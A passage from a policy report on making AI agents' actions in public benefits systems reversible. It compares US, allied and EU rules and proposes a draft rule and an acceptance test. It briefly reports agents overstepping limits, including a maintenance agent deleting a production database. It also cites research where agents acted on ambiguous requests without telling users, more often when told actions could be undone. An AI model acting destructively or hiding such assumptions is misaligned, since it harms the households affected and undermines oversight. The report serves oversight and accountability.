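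The remedy practice requires a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". This helps people who know something went wrong and have time to pursue it. If one in five of the example agency's 18,000 households appealed, the agency would correct 3,600 cases and leave 14,400 closed, costing those families $4.3 million a month. The practice does not direct an agency that has lost an appeal to look for other cases with the same fault.

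The memo's history may explain its emphasis on appeals. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the memo and its Biden-era predecessor to a decade of advocacy that led to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That work was mainly about unfair decisions, for which an appeal is a natural remedy, but an appeal is a poor way to repair a damaged database.

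M-25-21 still appears to be in force unchanged. The White House list of OMB memos, which runs to June 24, 2026, shows no memo whose title suggests it amends or replaces M-25-21, and OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) refers agencies back to M-25-21's requirements. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) explains that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

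### How an agent can fall outside the memo

Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights, safety, access to important government services, or certain other interests. AI used to decide whether someone stays eligible for a benefit is presumed to be high-impact. To rebut the presumption, an official must give the agency's chief AI officer a written explanation, and the agency must publish a summary.

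Agencies disagree about what counts as a principal basis. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact. OPM's reasoning, quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), is that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards, and added that a number of agencies had used similar logic in their latest lists of AI uses.

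A benefits agency could use OPM's reasoning if it had a worker approve each closure. But a real review of the example agency's closures would take 25 hours of staff time a day, which may be unrealistic after staffing cuts like those Will described. An agency could therefore avoid the safeguards by relying on a review it doesn't have the staff to carry out. M-25-21 partly supports the stricter reading, because it says AI can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

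Maintenance work is harder to classify. Suppose an office uses an agent to free up storage in its database. The agent makes no decisions about households, so the office would probably not list it as high-impact. If it then deleted the case table, 400,000 households could lose access to their benefits. A lawyer could argue that the definition covers "actions" as well as decisions, and that deleting the table is an action with a material effect on access to services. But agencies classify AI before they deploy it, based on what they expect it to do, and they would not expect a maintenance agent to delete the case table. The agent that destroyed the PocketOS database, for example, was trying to fix an unrelated problem.

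The memo also covers only the functions that depend on AI, not the rest of the computer system. It therefore does not cover the overnight batches that spread a wrong closure to other programs, or the backups that staff would need to repair the error.

The memo doesn't count automation that follows only human-written rules as AI, so the Kansas script that closes cases with overdue reviews would be exempt even if a federal agency ran it. When an office follows the sensible advice to have an agent hand its database changes to a fixed script, the memo oddly covers the agent's choice of cases but not the script that changes them.

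Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People should be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so a six-month pilot with 20,000 of the example agency's households might qualify, even though a faulty agent could close all of their cases in under 17 hours.

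A chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. These conditions make waivers the most visible way around the safeguards. If an agency instead decides that an AI use isn't high-impact, and the use isn't on the list of those presumed to be, the agency doesn't have to publish anything about that decision beyond its ordinary inventory of AI uses.

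### Backup and change controls

Federal systems must also meet security rules that apply whether or not they use AI. Before a system runs, a senior official has to formally accept its risks by granting an authorization to operate. This process is separate from the one in M-25-21. The official starts from one of the three security baselines in SP 800-53B, depending on how much harm the system's failure could do. A benefits system that holds many Social Security numbers would normally be at least moderate-impact.

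The underlying catalogue, SP 800-53, is now at version 5.2.0 and has 1,014 active controls and enhancements, according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the program that assesses cloud services for federal use. The table shows those most relevant to recovery and the lowest impact level at which NIST includes each in a baseline. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists the same levels for the backup controls.

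| Control | What the agency must do | Included from |
|---|---|---|
| CP-9 | Back up data, system settings and documentation | Low |
| CP-9(1) | Test that backups are reliable and intact | Moderate |
| CP-9(2) | Restore a sample from backup when it tests its contingency plan | High |
| CP-9(3) | Store copies of critical software and security information separately | High |
| CP-9(5) | Transfer backups to another storage site | High |
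| CP-9(8) | Protect backups with cryptography | Moderate |
| CP-10 | Recover the system to a known state after a disruption, compromise or failure | Low |
| CP-10(2) | Recover transactions in systems that process them | Moderate |
| CP-10(4) | Be able to restore components within a set time | High |
| CM-2(3) | Keep earlier configurations to support rollback | Moderate |
| CM-3 | Review, approve and record changes to the system | Moderate |
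| CM-3(1) | Automate the approval process and block unapproved changes | High |
| CM-3(2) | Test changes before completing them | Moderate |
| CM-3(4) | Include security and privacy staff in decisions about changes | Moderate |
| CM-3(6) | Manage cryptography under the same change process | High |

These controls would have helped Knight Capital or the South Korean data center more than the example agency. CP-9, reproduced in *CP-9 System Backup*, lets each organization choose how often to back up, as long as the frequency fits its recovery time and recovery point objectives. A midnight backup could therefore satisfy even the high baseline, but at the example agency that backup already contained 7,200 of the wrong closures. None of the baselines requires an immutable backup, and CP-9(7), which would require two people to delete a backup, is also optional.

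Two entries in the table involve rollback, but neither covers an agent's individual actions. CM-2(3) lets an agency return to an earlier configuration, but doing so wouldn't reopen any cases. That configuration could include an agent's old instructions if the agency treats them as part of it. CP-10(2) covers techniques such as transaction rollback, which cancels changes that failed partway through, so it wouldn't undo the 18,000 closures, none of which failed.

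CM-3 has a similar limit. It governs changes to the system, such as new code, but closing a case is ordinary use. Under CM-3, an office could formally approve a new screen layout and still let an agent close cases without any approval. The baseline for low-impact systems doesn't include CM-3.

Agencies can tailor the baselines, adding controls or removing them with a documented reason. State offices may have to meet similar controls under state policy or as a condition of receiving federal data.

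### NIST's unfinished rules for agents

NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI through overlays, which add or adjust controls for a particular kind of system. It published a concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) on August 14, 2025. Two of the five proposed overlays are for agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together.

Neither has reached a public draft. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposed use cases in its October 20, 2026 update. The only overlay with a published outline covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. NIST released that outline as a discussion draft in January 2026 and asked for first comments by February 13. In the October update, NIST also renamed the project COSIS to follow the president's order on "super intelligence", so an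 auditor searching for the old name may miss newer documents.

The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Protecting integrity could easily include restoring a record that an agent has wrongly changed, and NIST could add optional controls such as CP-9(7) to the agent overlays. But the overlays will be guidelines, so they won't bind an agency unless OMB or the agency requires them. Until then, an official deciding whether to authorize an agent has to work out which ordinary controls apply.

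### Guidance written for agents

Government guidance written specifically about agents mentions reversibility much more often. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its May 2026 guide with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is close to the inventory that Waghmare and Sufi propose, but adds a severity rating. The guide also calls for human control points, including the ability to interrupt a task while it runs and to reverse it afterwards.

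The guide's conclusion puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. In the example agency, that would favor holding closures until 10:00, even though this would delay some correct changes by a day. The guide also advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Closing food assistance cases is neither, so an agency that followed this advice would not have given the agent that work. The guide isn't binding, however, and describes itself as general material.

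The Government of Canada's guide goes further on recovery, making recoverability one of two principles for agents, alongside limits on what they can do. Staff should be able to pause or stop an agent and quickly return it to a safe and stable state. The stop switch should be outside the agent, and the agent's actions should go into a log it can't change. The guide suggests measuring the time to pause, the time to fix and the number of affected cases. A shared cap of 500 closures a day would have cut the example agency's time to pause from 15 hours to 25 minutes.

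The Canadian guide also recommends that a person confirm any action that changes a system, unless the action is both "demonstrably low" in expected impact and "trivially reversible". Closing a family's food benefits case would still need confirmation even if staff could reopen it with one click, because the family might miss a month's food.

Where a full undo is impossible, Canadian departments should have lawyers identify uses for which an agent would be inappropriate. The lawyers should also look for laws that prohibit a reversal the software can perform. This review is a useful addition to a technical inventory because a program might be able to reinstate a revoked licence in a second while the law reserves that decision for a hearing officer. The guide is advisory, but under it staff should also check whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments,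 applies. The directive's impact questionnaire already covers reversibility.

Australia uses stronger wording but requires less. The Australian Government's AI technical standard has an addendum on agents. Under its criterion AGT.1.2, agencies "must" identify effective human oversight and intervene when necessary. A list beneath the criterion includes enabling people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. The addendum doesn't make clear whether every listed item is mandatory or only an example of good oversight.

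An agency can also choose whether a person approves an action before it happens (a human in the loop) or watches and can step in (a human on the loop). A person who is only watching has little chance to stop an instant payment, which becomes final within seconds. Agencies should therefore read the criterion as requiring approval before an irreversible action, though its wording allows a weaker interpretation. The addendum doesn't call for agencies to restore records after a mistake.

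### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law among these texts that mentions reversing what an AI system produces. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The provider, meaning the organization that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that the people overseeing it can "disregard, override or reverse" its output and can bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. An agency that builds its own agent would normally be the provider.

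Reversing an output doesn't necessarily reverse its effects. If an agent closes a case, a button that reopens it would arguably satisfy Article 14, even if the closure had already ended the family's child care plan. The Act also requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and doesn't specify how many outputs a person must be able to reverse at once. A system that only let staff reopen cases one by one would leave the example agency with 1,500 hours of work.

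The maintenance gap exists in the EU too. The Act identifies these high-risk systems by their intended purpose, so an agent meant to tidy a database may not count as one. Even a system intended for a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

Article 14 was due to apply to benefit systems from August 2, 2026, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postpone the date to December 2, 2027. The original Act also gave some systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030, so agencies should check the current consolidated text before they sign a contract.

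### The rules side by side

| Text | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Rollback | Stop function | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Yes | US federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Not mentioned | A fail-safe "when practicable" | Yes, with review or appeal |
| SP 800-53B baselines | Yes, with tailoring | US federal systems, except national security systems | Backups and old configurations, not an agent's individual actions | None specific to agents | Approval of system changes, from moderate impact |
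| NIST's agent overlays | No, and no public draft exists | Organizations that use SP 800-53 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Allied guidance | No | Mainly government, critical infrastructure and industry | Yes, for the agent's behavior and its tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Canada's guide | No | Canadian federal institutions | Yes, where feasible | Yes | Yes |
| Australia's addendum | Worded as mandatory | Australian government agencies | Not mentioned | Intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions | Yes |
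| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Yes, for benefit systems from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI | Reversal of an output | Yes | Yes |

In general, the texts that cover undoing an agent's actions in the most detail have the least legal force. Timing explains part of this. NIST published its baselines in 2020, when few agencies would have considered giving a language model write access, and wrote the recovery controls mainly for outages and attacks. The allied and Canadian guides deal with agents that act on their own. Article 14 shows that lawmakers can put reversal into a binding rule, but its duty covers only the system's output, while most of the repair work comes from what other systems and people do with that output.

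A US federal benefits office could therefore meet the binding requirements with a nightly backup, a pause button and an appeals process. Neither M-25-21 nor the baselines would require it to show in advance that staff could reopen thousands of wrongly closed cases before the next payment file.

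## Writing and enforcing a reversibility requirement

A binding requirement could be short. It would mainly bar agencies from giving an AI agent write access until they have shown, in a test, that staff can stop the agent and repair what it has changed. The draft below is for a federal agency, and most of its numbers are open to reasonable disagreement.

### A draft rule

1. This rule covers every system in which an AI agent can change or delete a record, send a payment or message, or change anyone's access. It applies whatever the system is for, and also when the agent works through another program or a worker's login.
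2. The agency must list every call the agent's login allows and give each one a class and a severity rating. Any call missing from the list is R4 (irreversible).
3. Each class must have at least the controls in the table below.
4. The agency must set time limits for stopping the agent and for restoring records. Staff must be able to finish repairs before the wrong changes reach the public.
5. A named person must approve every irreversible action before the agent takes it.
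6. A senior official may waive a control for up to 180 days, and must publish the reason, the end date and a substitute control. Nobody may waive the log or the stop switch.
7. The agent gets write access only after the system passes a test run by people who didn't build it. Access ends after a year, or when the agency changes the model or tools, unless the system passes again.
8. The agency must name the people who can stop the agent and the people who can order a reversal.

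| Class | Minimum control |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | A log of each call |
| R1, restorable | A saved copy before each change, a daily cap, and a restore that spares later edits |
| R2, compensable | A tested compensating action, and a cap on both cases and dollars |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's approval of each action or previewed batch, and a named official who can carry out the recovery |
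| R4, irreversible | A person's approval of each action, and two people's approval for destroying backups, logs or keys |

M-25-21 applies its safeguards based on a decision's impact, so people can disagree about what counts as a "principal basis". Under this draft, an auditor only has to read the permissions on an agent's login to tell whether the agent is covered. An agent that tidies a database would be covered because it can delete records.

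An entry in the list needs more than the name of an undo command, because the command may work only under certain conditions. In Git, for example, Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a saved version restored the files but lost the markers of an unfinished merge if the user was partway through merging two versions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent's manifest, the file describing what it can do, name a compensating action for every reversible tool. Software could then run the action without waiting for someone to handle a support ticket.

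For R1 actions, the agent acts first and notifies staff afterwards, so the notice has to be useful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent may act on an unconfirmed assumption only if it tells the user about the assumption while the action can still be undone. A notice that reads "address updated" would fail this standard if the agent had found two people with the same name and picked one.

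The time limits in item 4 depend on the cap, because staff may have to repair every case the agent can change before something stops it. An agency that can't meet its limit can lower the cap, assign more workers or write better repair software.

Stopping an agent can also hurt someone. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on an apartment and then receives an improper demand for the user's bank history. A security monitor halts the work, and the user loses the deposit and the apartment. Bhatia and Neuman propose a short summary at every halt, listing what the agent finished, what the software undid, what is pending and what is irreversible. A benefits office would need the same list for each household whose case was half processed.

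Agencies are most likely to avoid the rule through waivers. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared four agencies' plans for complying with M-25-21. Two expected no waivers, and the other two hadn't disclosed whether they had any. Publishing each waiver with an end date would let an auditor see which ones an agency keeps renewing.

### An acceptance test with 500 wrong closures

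The example agency could run the test in item 7 on a copy of its system, with 10,000 invented households and stand-ins for the print vendor and the card contractor.

1. At 18:00, the testers give the agent a misread income rule and leave every safeguard on. They record how many cases it closes before something stops it. In a separate run, they press the stop switch and time how long the agent keeps writing.
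2. The testers turn the safeguards off and close more cases under the agent's login until 500 are wrongly closed, which is the most the daily cap should ever allow.
3. They enter 60 legitimate changes to those cases. Fifty households report a new address, and ten ask to leave the program.
4. The overnight batches run as usual.
5. At 09:00, the testers tell the staff on duty only that something went wrong with the closures, and the staff begin the repair.

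| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time to stop | 25 minutes without human help, and one minute after someone presses the switch |
| Time to restore | By 11:00, 490 cases are open again with their linked care plans, and the noon file pays all of them |
| Later edits preserved | All 50 new addresses remain, and the ten households that asked to leave stay closed |
| Letters sent | None to the 490 households, and one to each of the ten |

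Unless the test checks later edits, an office could meet the time limit by reloading the copy from 18:00, which would erase 50 addresses and reopen ten cases against the households' wishes. The testers should also record how many hours of work the repair takes. Reopening 490 cases by hand takes about 41 hours, so an office with 21 free workers could pass without any repair software. The same method would take 1,500 hours if the cap failed and the agent closed 18,000 cases. Even if all 490 cases are restored correctly, the office can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 0.6 percent of similar cases would fail, or roughly 110 households in 18,000.

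A vendor's demonstration on another system is a poor substitute for a test on the agency's own. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. An agency's case system differs from a vendor's demonstration system in many more ways than these browsers differ from each other. The testers should also change the fault each time and keep the date secret, so that the office doesn't just practice repairing one known mistake.

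### What the securities regulators learned

The draft rule mostly specifies required results rather than technologies. Financial regulators first tried specifying a technology. In 1997, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 17a-4(f), which required securities brokers to keep any electronic records in write-once storage. The SEC had optical disks in mind. It had to explain in 2003 that other hardware was acceptable, and in 2019 that software alone could be enough.

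Brokers complied, but many kept the write-once copy only to satisfy the rule. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), they did their daily work in other systems, and the regulator's staff usually asked for records from those systems too, because those records were easier to search. Staff wanted the write-once copy mainly when they suspected that someone had altered a record. Trade associations complained that the copies were static snapshots that a firm couldn't use to resume operations after a disaster.

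In 2017, the associations asked for a looser rule requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because such a standard has no "specific and testable outcome". Its 2022 amendments let brokers choose between write-once storage and an audit trail that can recreate the original record after someone changes or deletes it. Brokers could then meet the rule with the systems they already used for business.

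A government rule should likewise name a result that someone can test, but a harder one than the SEC's. A broker must be able to produce an original record, while a benefits office may have to put thousands of records back into use within hours. An audit trail in the live system is also little help if an administrator can delete it, as GSA found when it lost its audit logs along with its databases. The rule should therefore require that staff be able to recreate the records even after someone with an administrator's login has tried to destroy them. An office would probably need a locked or offline copy to pass today, but the rule wouldn't have to mention either, so a better method could replace them without an amendment.

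The SEC's rule requires the log to identify an individual only "if applicable", because a commenter pointed out that an automated process often makes the change. This exception would be a mistake for AI agents, whose logs should always identify the agent, its version and the person responsible for it.

Specifying results in the rule also makes it harder for vendors to tailor it to their own products. Nextgov's commentary *When AI agents go rogue, the federal government needs reversible resilience*, by an executive of Rubrik, argues that agencies shouldn't use any system for sensitive work if they can't audit, explain and reverse it. This standard is close to the draft above, but Rubrik sells recovery software. Under a results-based rule, an agency could pass the test with or without such software.

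### Who could impose it, and who could take it away

| Instrument | Who can impose it | Who can withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo | OMB's director | OMB's director, or the president by order | A day |
| Security baseline | NIST writes it, and federal policy makes agencies apply it | NIST for everyone, or an agency that tailors it for one system | Months or years for everyone, a day for one system |
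| Authorization to operate | The official who accepts the system's risks | The same official or a successor | A day |
| Contract clause | A contracting officer for one contract, or federal procurement regulators for many | The agency for one contract, or the regulators | Days for one contract, usually months for a regulation |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, in the same way | Usually years |

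A memo is the quickest way to start. Friedler and Selbst call OMB's AI memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow. A memo therefore suits the draft rule, which is mostly procedure. But memos are easy to replace. OMB issued the Biden administration's main AI memo on March 28, 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it on April 3, 2025.

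Another recent memo shows that a requirement set by memo can be shorter-lived than one set by statute. OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) required large agencies' chief information officers to report the technology contracts they approve each month. The duty was to end in October 2026, after six reports, unless OMB extended it. The underlying law, which forbids those agencies to sign such contracts without the chief information officer's approval, dates from 2014 and has no end date.

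The test fits naturally into the authorization to operate, which a federal system needs before it can run. An official could refuse to sign until the agent passed, and NIST could support this by adding the test to its planned overlays for agents. However, the same official can decide that a risk is acceptable, perhaps under pressure from a manager who has already announced the launch date.

Contracts reach the vendors. An agency often needs a vendor to restore a database, keep an old model available or hand over logs, and neither a memo nor a baseline obliges a company to do that without a contract. Memo M-26-04, which OMB issued on December 11, 2025, shows how the government can turn a policy on AI into contract terms. Its subject is political bias in language models, but its method would work for reversibility:

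- Every new solicitation or order for a language model must include the terms.
- Agencies should add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract.
- Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026.
- Contracts should treat the terms as material to payment, so that an agency can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

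The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it, although terms already in a contract could outlast it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for being lenient toward existing contracts, such as the 18-month one that xAI signed in September 2025. The memo calls for documents from vendors, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, but not for independent testing. A reversibility clause that required only documents would have the same weakness, and vendors would supply a recovery plan that nobody had tested.

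A reversibility clause must also cover subcontractors, because the company that sells an agent may rent its database from another company. The General Services Administration has been drafting a clause on data safeguards that would cover them. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft, contracting officers "must insert" the clause in contracts for AI. The draft also covered change management and would have overridden vendors' own terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). GSA revised it and published a proposed rule in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the duties would apply throughout the supply chain, even to companies with no government contract. A reversibility clause could require the same companies to help restore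 records.

It would probably be best for Congress to put the scope and the test (items 1 and 7 of the draft) into a statute and leave the numbers to OMB and NIST, who can revise them as agents improve. Until Congress acted, OMB could issue the whole rule as a memo. Neither OMB's memos nor the federal baselines would automatically bind a state benefits office, so Congress or the federal agency that funds the program would have to make the test a condition of that funding.

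### Box-ticking, cost and delay

Agencies have a poor record of carrying out rules on AI. Langevin cites a 2023 study which found that agencies had verifiably carried out fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by federal AI policies, and that nearly half had failed to publish a required list of their AI uses. Another rule could only add paperwork. The draft is meant to avoid this by making write access depend on a measured result and expire by default, so an agency that does nothing loses it. An agency could still choose easy faults or friendly testers, though letting its inspector general choose both would help.

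A related worry is that the technology isn't ready. The survey *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and rollback of outside effects such as payments was even rarer. That is a good reason not to require agencies to buy agents with built-in rollback, but it is a weaker objection to the draft requirement. An agency can meet the requirement by putting saved copies, caps and holding areas around the agent, and by using prior approval where rollback is impossible. If an agency can't add these safeguards to an old system yet, its agent can still read records and draft changes.

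Testing is a modest cost for a large office. Suppose each test occupies 12 people for two days, or 192 hours, and the office runs four a year because it changes models three times. At $40 an hour, that comes to about $31,000 a year. Reopening 18,000 cases by hand would cost $60,000 in staff time, so the savings in staff time cover the cost of testing only if the tests prevent one such failure every two years. Most of the benefit goes to households, which would otherwise miss $5.4 million in payments. A small office has to do nearly as much testing for far fewer households, and Langevin warns that agencies with few staff already struggle to set up basic AI oversight. Several small offices could share a gateway and a team of testers.

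Approvals and holds will also slow some decisions. In the example agency, they would apply mainly to closures and cuts, while the agent could still make awards and increases under a cap. The agency should publish households' waiting times for decisions from before and after it adopts the rule. If waits grow, officials can identify actions for which reviewers rarely find a mistake, then test a lighter control before adopting it for those actions.

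### Does an undo guarantee encourage mistakes?

People who feel protected sometimes take more risks. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group scored higher on a laboratory measure of risk taking, even though the helmet couldn't protect them from anything in the task. Evidence from the road is less consistent. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites some studies in which helmet wearers rode faster and others in which helmets made no difference to speed.

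Some direct evidence about AI agents comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when there were two reservations under that name. For 13 older models, they also ran versions in which the tool's description included a statement that the agent could undo the action, and a restore tool was available. Some models that had previously refrained from acting did so more often in these versions. When the search was described as returning only the first match, the rate at which three models acted rose by 29 to 38 percentage points.

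That might be acceptable if the agents had told the user about the second reservation, but mostly they didn't. In the version where the search showed one reservation and a count of two, 12 of the 13 models acted at least sometimes, and 11 of those mentioned the second reservation in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. The newest Claude and GPT models weren't part of this test, but in the ordinary version, with no undo, they always looked up the second reservation and never acted. An agency should therefore test its own model with and without undo before assuming that it has this problem.

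Developers may respond to the same incentive. Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize that when mistakes are easy to undo, a developer may let an agent guess more often to spare users from confirmation requests, while other people have to deal with the rollbacks. Nobody has measured this in working systems. They propose permanently recording every rollback as part of the agent's reputation, much as airlines record near misses.

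An agency could lower an agent's cap when its error rate rises. It should base the rate on a random sample of the agent's work, not on the number of reversals, because managers would have a reason to leave mistakes in place if each reversal counted against their team. It is also sensible not to tell the agent which actions staff can undo, unless it needs to know to do its job.

### Who may order a reversal

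A reversal is itself a mass change to people's records, so the power to order one needs limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the authority to suspend a whole class of agents as a right that a particular person or body must hold. The authority to order reversals should be assigned the same way. At the example agency, any worker on duty could stop the agent. The head of operations could order the repair of wrongful closures and cuts, but would need a second person's approval for repairs above the daily cap.

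Reversals that take benefits away need more safeguards than reversals that restore them. If an agent has wrongly approved 1,000 households, cancelling those awards cuts off families who may have relied on the money. The rule should let staff restore benefits quickly but require them to follow the program's ordinary notice and appeal process before removing any. Otherwise, officials could use a reversal tool to avoid the process, as New York City says FEMA did when it took back $80 million.

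The people harmed by a mistake often can't see how it happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says the questions to settle about an agent's action include who authorized it, what evidence remains and who can inspect that evidence. A household that appeals should get the log entry for its case. If a hearing officer finds that the agent misread a rule, the decision should trigger a search for every other case decided the same way.

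Enforcement is hardest when an agency could reverse its actions but won't. An inspector general can investigate and report but can't order the agency to change a record. A federal court can, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets it set aside unlawful agency actions and compel actions the agency has unlawfully withheld. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), however, the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need for complete relief, so an injunction might reopen only their cases unless they sued on behalf of a class.

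Reversal tools would help the court order a repair and check that it worked. The court could use a log to identify every household that belongs in the class. Recent test results would make it hard for the agency to argue that a repair is impossible or would take a year, and the judge could use them to set a deadline. The judge could also order the agency to run the repair it had already tested, then check the result against the log.

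All of this depends on records that the agency controls. A locked copy that expires after 90 days could be gone before a judge rules, so the rule should extend the lock as soon as a dispute begins. It could also borrow from the securities rule, which deals with firms that withhold their records. SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a broker must have either an outside party or one of its own executives promise in writing to give regulators the records, and that person must have independent access to them. For an agency that is defying a court, the outside party is the better choice, because officials can dismiss an executive.

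Such a custodian could hold a current, read-only copy of the agent's log and give the court the list of affected households even if the agency refused. The custodian shouldn't be able to change the agency's records, since that would create another login that could close 18,000 cases. Agency staff would still have to carry out the reversal, and if they refused, the judge would have to rely on contempt of court.
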